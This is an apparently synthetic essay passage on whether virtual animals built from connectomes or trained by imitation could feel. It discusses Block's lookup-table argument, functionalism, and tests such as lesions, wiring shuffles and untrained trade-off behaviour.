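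Nobody could build a fly controlled by a lookup table. Even if each of the 148 sensors in Brunton and colleagues' fly could only be on or off, there would be 2¹⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10⁴⁴, possible combinations at a single moment. Two moments in a row would allow about 10⁸⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real controller has far less memory, so it must rely on general patterns, and a general pattern might turn out to be the mechanism. Block's machine shows that behavior can't prove how a controller works, but it gives little reason to think that an actual controller works like a table.

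Block's example is also about intelligence rather than feeling, but the argument carries over fairly easily. A table that lists responses to injury doesn't obviously feel pain, just as a table of puns isn't obviously witty. Block remarks elsewhere that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on what mental state causes them. A virtual rat that rolls onto its back might likewise be playing, or only matching a pose.

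*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior and that its inner processes are irrelevant. If this is right, an observer could detect the lack of intelligence by looking more carefully at what the machine does. That would be a reason to test virtual animals outside their training data, where a copy and an animal are most likely to differ.

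Block says that if programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, not its programmers'. By this standard, a virtual rat that works out a new route through a maze deserves more credit for intelligence than one that reproduces a recorded route. But inferring feeling from learning would still be as uncertain as it is in real rats.

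### If the controller does the same work

Many philosophers would object that a virtual animal could feel even though it is a program. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and its effects on behavior and other states. Suppose that pain in a fly is a state that is caused by injury, competes with hunger, and makes the fly protect the injured part and learn to avoid the danger. A controller in such a state would then also be in pain, whether the state consisted of activity in neurons or numbers in a computer.

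A functionalist can accept everything said above about copying. The recordings may explain why a controller behaves like a rat, but they don't settle what is happening inside it. Our own feelings came from natural selection, and that doesn't make them unreal. The important question is whether the controller does the same internal work as a rat's brain, and the odds calculation shows only that behavior is weak evidence about that.

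*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if a mimic matched a conscious being on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to call one conscious and not the other. But it allows that someone who thinks consciousness requires particular biological properties could reasonably prefer another explanation. No virtual animal comes close to matching a real one on every measure, since the measures would include internal activity. The two also differ empirically in how they came about.

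Some also argue that feelings don't require our kind of biology. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* assumes that the universe contains at least a thousand behaviorally sophisticated species made of substantially different materials. If some species made of different materials are conscious, consciousness doesn't depend on one particular material. Even if this argument is right, it shows only that some beings very different from us could be conscious, not that a virtual rat could be.

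*Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) takes the more cautious view that, without a deep explanation of consciousness, we can still use what we know about humans to find markers of consciousness in other organisms, but we should remain agnostic about an advanced AI. On this view, we can treat a real bee's choices as evidence and withhold judgment about a virtual bee that makes the same choices. A functionalist would ask why the same marker should count less in a machine, and the best answer is that our inference about the real bee also relies on its shared ancestry with us.

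The functionalist's case is strongest for an accurate emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. If the emulation is detailed enough to include everything that matters for feeling, it has the same mechanism as the real animal, and its behavior has the same explanation.

Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model might copy the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, just as recordings of a walking rat contain far too little to determine the state of the rat's.

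Current models built from connectomes leave out a lot that may matter. The simulated flies built by Minnick and colleagues and by Muñoz Arias have no neuromodulation, the process by which chemicals such as dopamine change how whole groups of neurons respond. A model that copied only a worm's wiring would leave out tyramine, which is part of the mechanism behind the worm's trade-offs.

Our doubts about whether an animal is sentient also apply to its emulation. Suppose we think a fly has a 40% chance of being sentient, and an emulation has a 50% chance of keeping everything that matters for feeling. If the emulation can feel only when both are true, it has a 20% chance of being sentient. Even a perfect emulation would have only a 40% chance.

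### Tests that look inside

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) recommends paying less attention to how AI systems behave and more to how they are built and what they compute. This advice is easier to follow for a virtual animal than for a real one. As Wang-Chen and Ramdya point out, researchers can in principle observe and change every part of a simulation, so they can check where a behavior comes from.

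One test is to remove part of the controller. Minnick and colleagues put their fly in an arena with three odor sources behind a wall, and it reached all three in each of 20 runs. When they removed its mushroom body, it never reached any of them, though it still walked and avoided walls. When they instead removed the same number of neurons (4,608) at random, it reached 2.55 sources on average. The mushroom body mattered much more for this task than a random set of neurons of the same size.

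But when they removed the mushroom body and fixed the approach score near its normal value, the fly again reached all three sources in every run. The lesion had removed only that score, not the fly's ability to find its way, although the first result alone could easily have suggested otherwise.

A better test of trade-offs would copy the experiment on real worms in which destroying the interneuron AIB removed the effect of hunger. If silencing AIB in a virtual worm had the same result, and silencing other neurons didn't, the model would match the worm's mechanism as well as its choices. This test can't be run on a controller trained only by imitation, because none of its artificial neurons corresponds to AIB.

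Shuffling the wiring tests whether the particular connections matter. Muñoz Arias did this at five levels for two fly connectomes and looked at the feeding neuron MN9. MN9 stopped firing when each neuron's connections went to random targets anywhere in the nervous system, but kept firing when the new targets were of the same cell type as the old ones. It almost stopped when every connection stayed in place but the numbers of synapses were shuffled. Feeding therefore depends on which types of cell connect and how strongly, but much less on the exact partners. This is good evidence that the response comes from the fly's wiring.

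The number of shuffled networks matters too. Muñoz Arias usually compared the real wiring with five at each level. Even if the real wiring were no different from the shuffled networks, it would have the highest or lowest of the six results a third of the time. With *n* shuffled networks, the chance is 2 ÷ (*n* + 1), so lowering it to 5% would take 39 networks. Muñoz Arias therefore relies on results that hold at several levels and in both connectomes.

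Even a clear difference between real and shuffled wiring can mislead. In the rebuilt odor experiment with the female connectome, shuffled networks found far fewer sources than the real one. With the male connectome, they found more, 23.6 sources against 19.7 for the real network. The network affected the fly's steering only through the approach score, so the test compared how large a score each network produced. Muñoz Arias concludes that a shuffling test can be only as specific as the connection between the network and the body.

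What researchers measure after shuffling a brain's wiring also matters. According to *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), the size of a larval fly brain's overall response depends on the number and strength of connections between neurons, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go. A shuffle that preserves the number and strength of connections could leave the overall response unchanged but send signals to the wrong places.

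Researchers can also change the body and keep the wiring. Muñoz Arias replaced the virtual fly's leg motors with several other types, including simulated muscles that could only pull. The leg still resisted a push in 39 of 40 combinations of connectome and motor settings. Walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimeters per second depending on the motor, but an engineered controller produced the steps in any case. A behavior that persists through such changes is more likely to come from the nervous system.

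Another test checks whether the animal is responding to its surroundings or repeating a fixed sequence. Minnick and colleagues recorded their fly's leg commands, turned the fly by 30° at the start and played the same commands back with its senses disconnected. It reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it could sense the odor from the same starting position. Muñoz Arias ran a similar check on a fly without the hand-written rule, and that fly reached 5.0 sources with its senses and 4.4 without them. It had beaten a random walk, but mostly because of the shape of its path.

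The most direct way to deal with the problem of copying is to test behavior that nobody trained. Researchers could train a virtual rat to find food and, separately, to leave hot places, but never give it both tasks at once. They could then put food on a hot floor and vary the heat, the amount of food and the rat's hunger. If the virtual rat's choices changed smoothly with all three, copying the choices of real rats couldn't explain the result.

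The separate lessons could still determine the result. Suppose the program gave 2 points for each unit of food and took away 1 for each unit of heat. A rat that accepted up to 2 units of heat for 1 unit of food might only be reflecting those numbers. Researchers would have to vary the points across several copies of the rat and see whether their exchange rates followed. Even if they didn't, the choice could come from any of the mechanisms Brown and Birch list, including the three that involve no feeling.

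Failure would also be hard to interpret. A virtual rat that ignored the heat might lack any capacity for feeling, or it might never have learned that heat has any effect. Real animals have evolved needs, whereas a virtual animal has only the needs that its makers include or that emerge in training.

Checking whether a model predicts real neural activity comes closest to comparing its mechanism with the animal's. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using recordings that the model's makers didn't use to build it. They add that many different models often fit recordings of an undisturbed brain, so researchers also need to test how the brain responds when they stimulate or silence particular neurons.

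A match between a model's neurons and a real animal's can still mislead if it comes from the movement itself. The worm neurons in Brunton and colleagues' virtual fly were active rhythmically because its legs were moving rhythmically. They would probably match any real fly neuron that fires in time with the steps, even though they come from a worm. Aldarondo and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their network predicted the rat's neural activity better than the rat's movements did.

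For trade-offs, recordings from neurons that respond to reward, such as those Shizgal and Conover's electrodes stimulated, matter more than recordings from regions that control movement. Researchers could record these neurons while a rat decides whether to cross a cold tunnel for something sweet, then check whether a virtual rat's network predicts their activity at new combinations of cold and sweetness. If it does, and if disrupting the matching part of the network changes the virtual rat's choices as disrupting the neurons changes a real rat's, the two probably weigh cold against sweetness in the same way.
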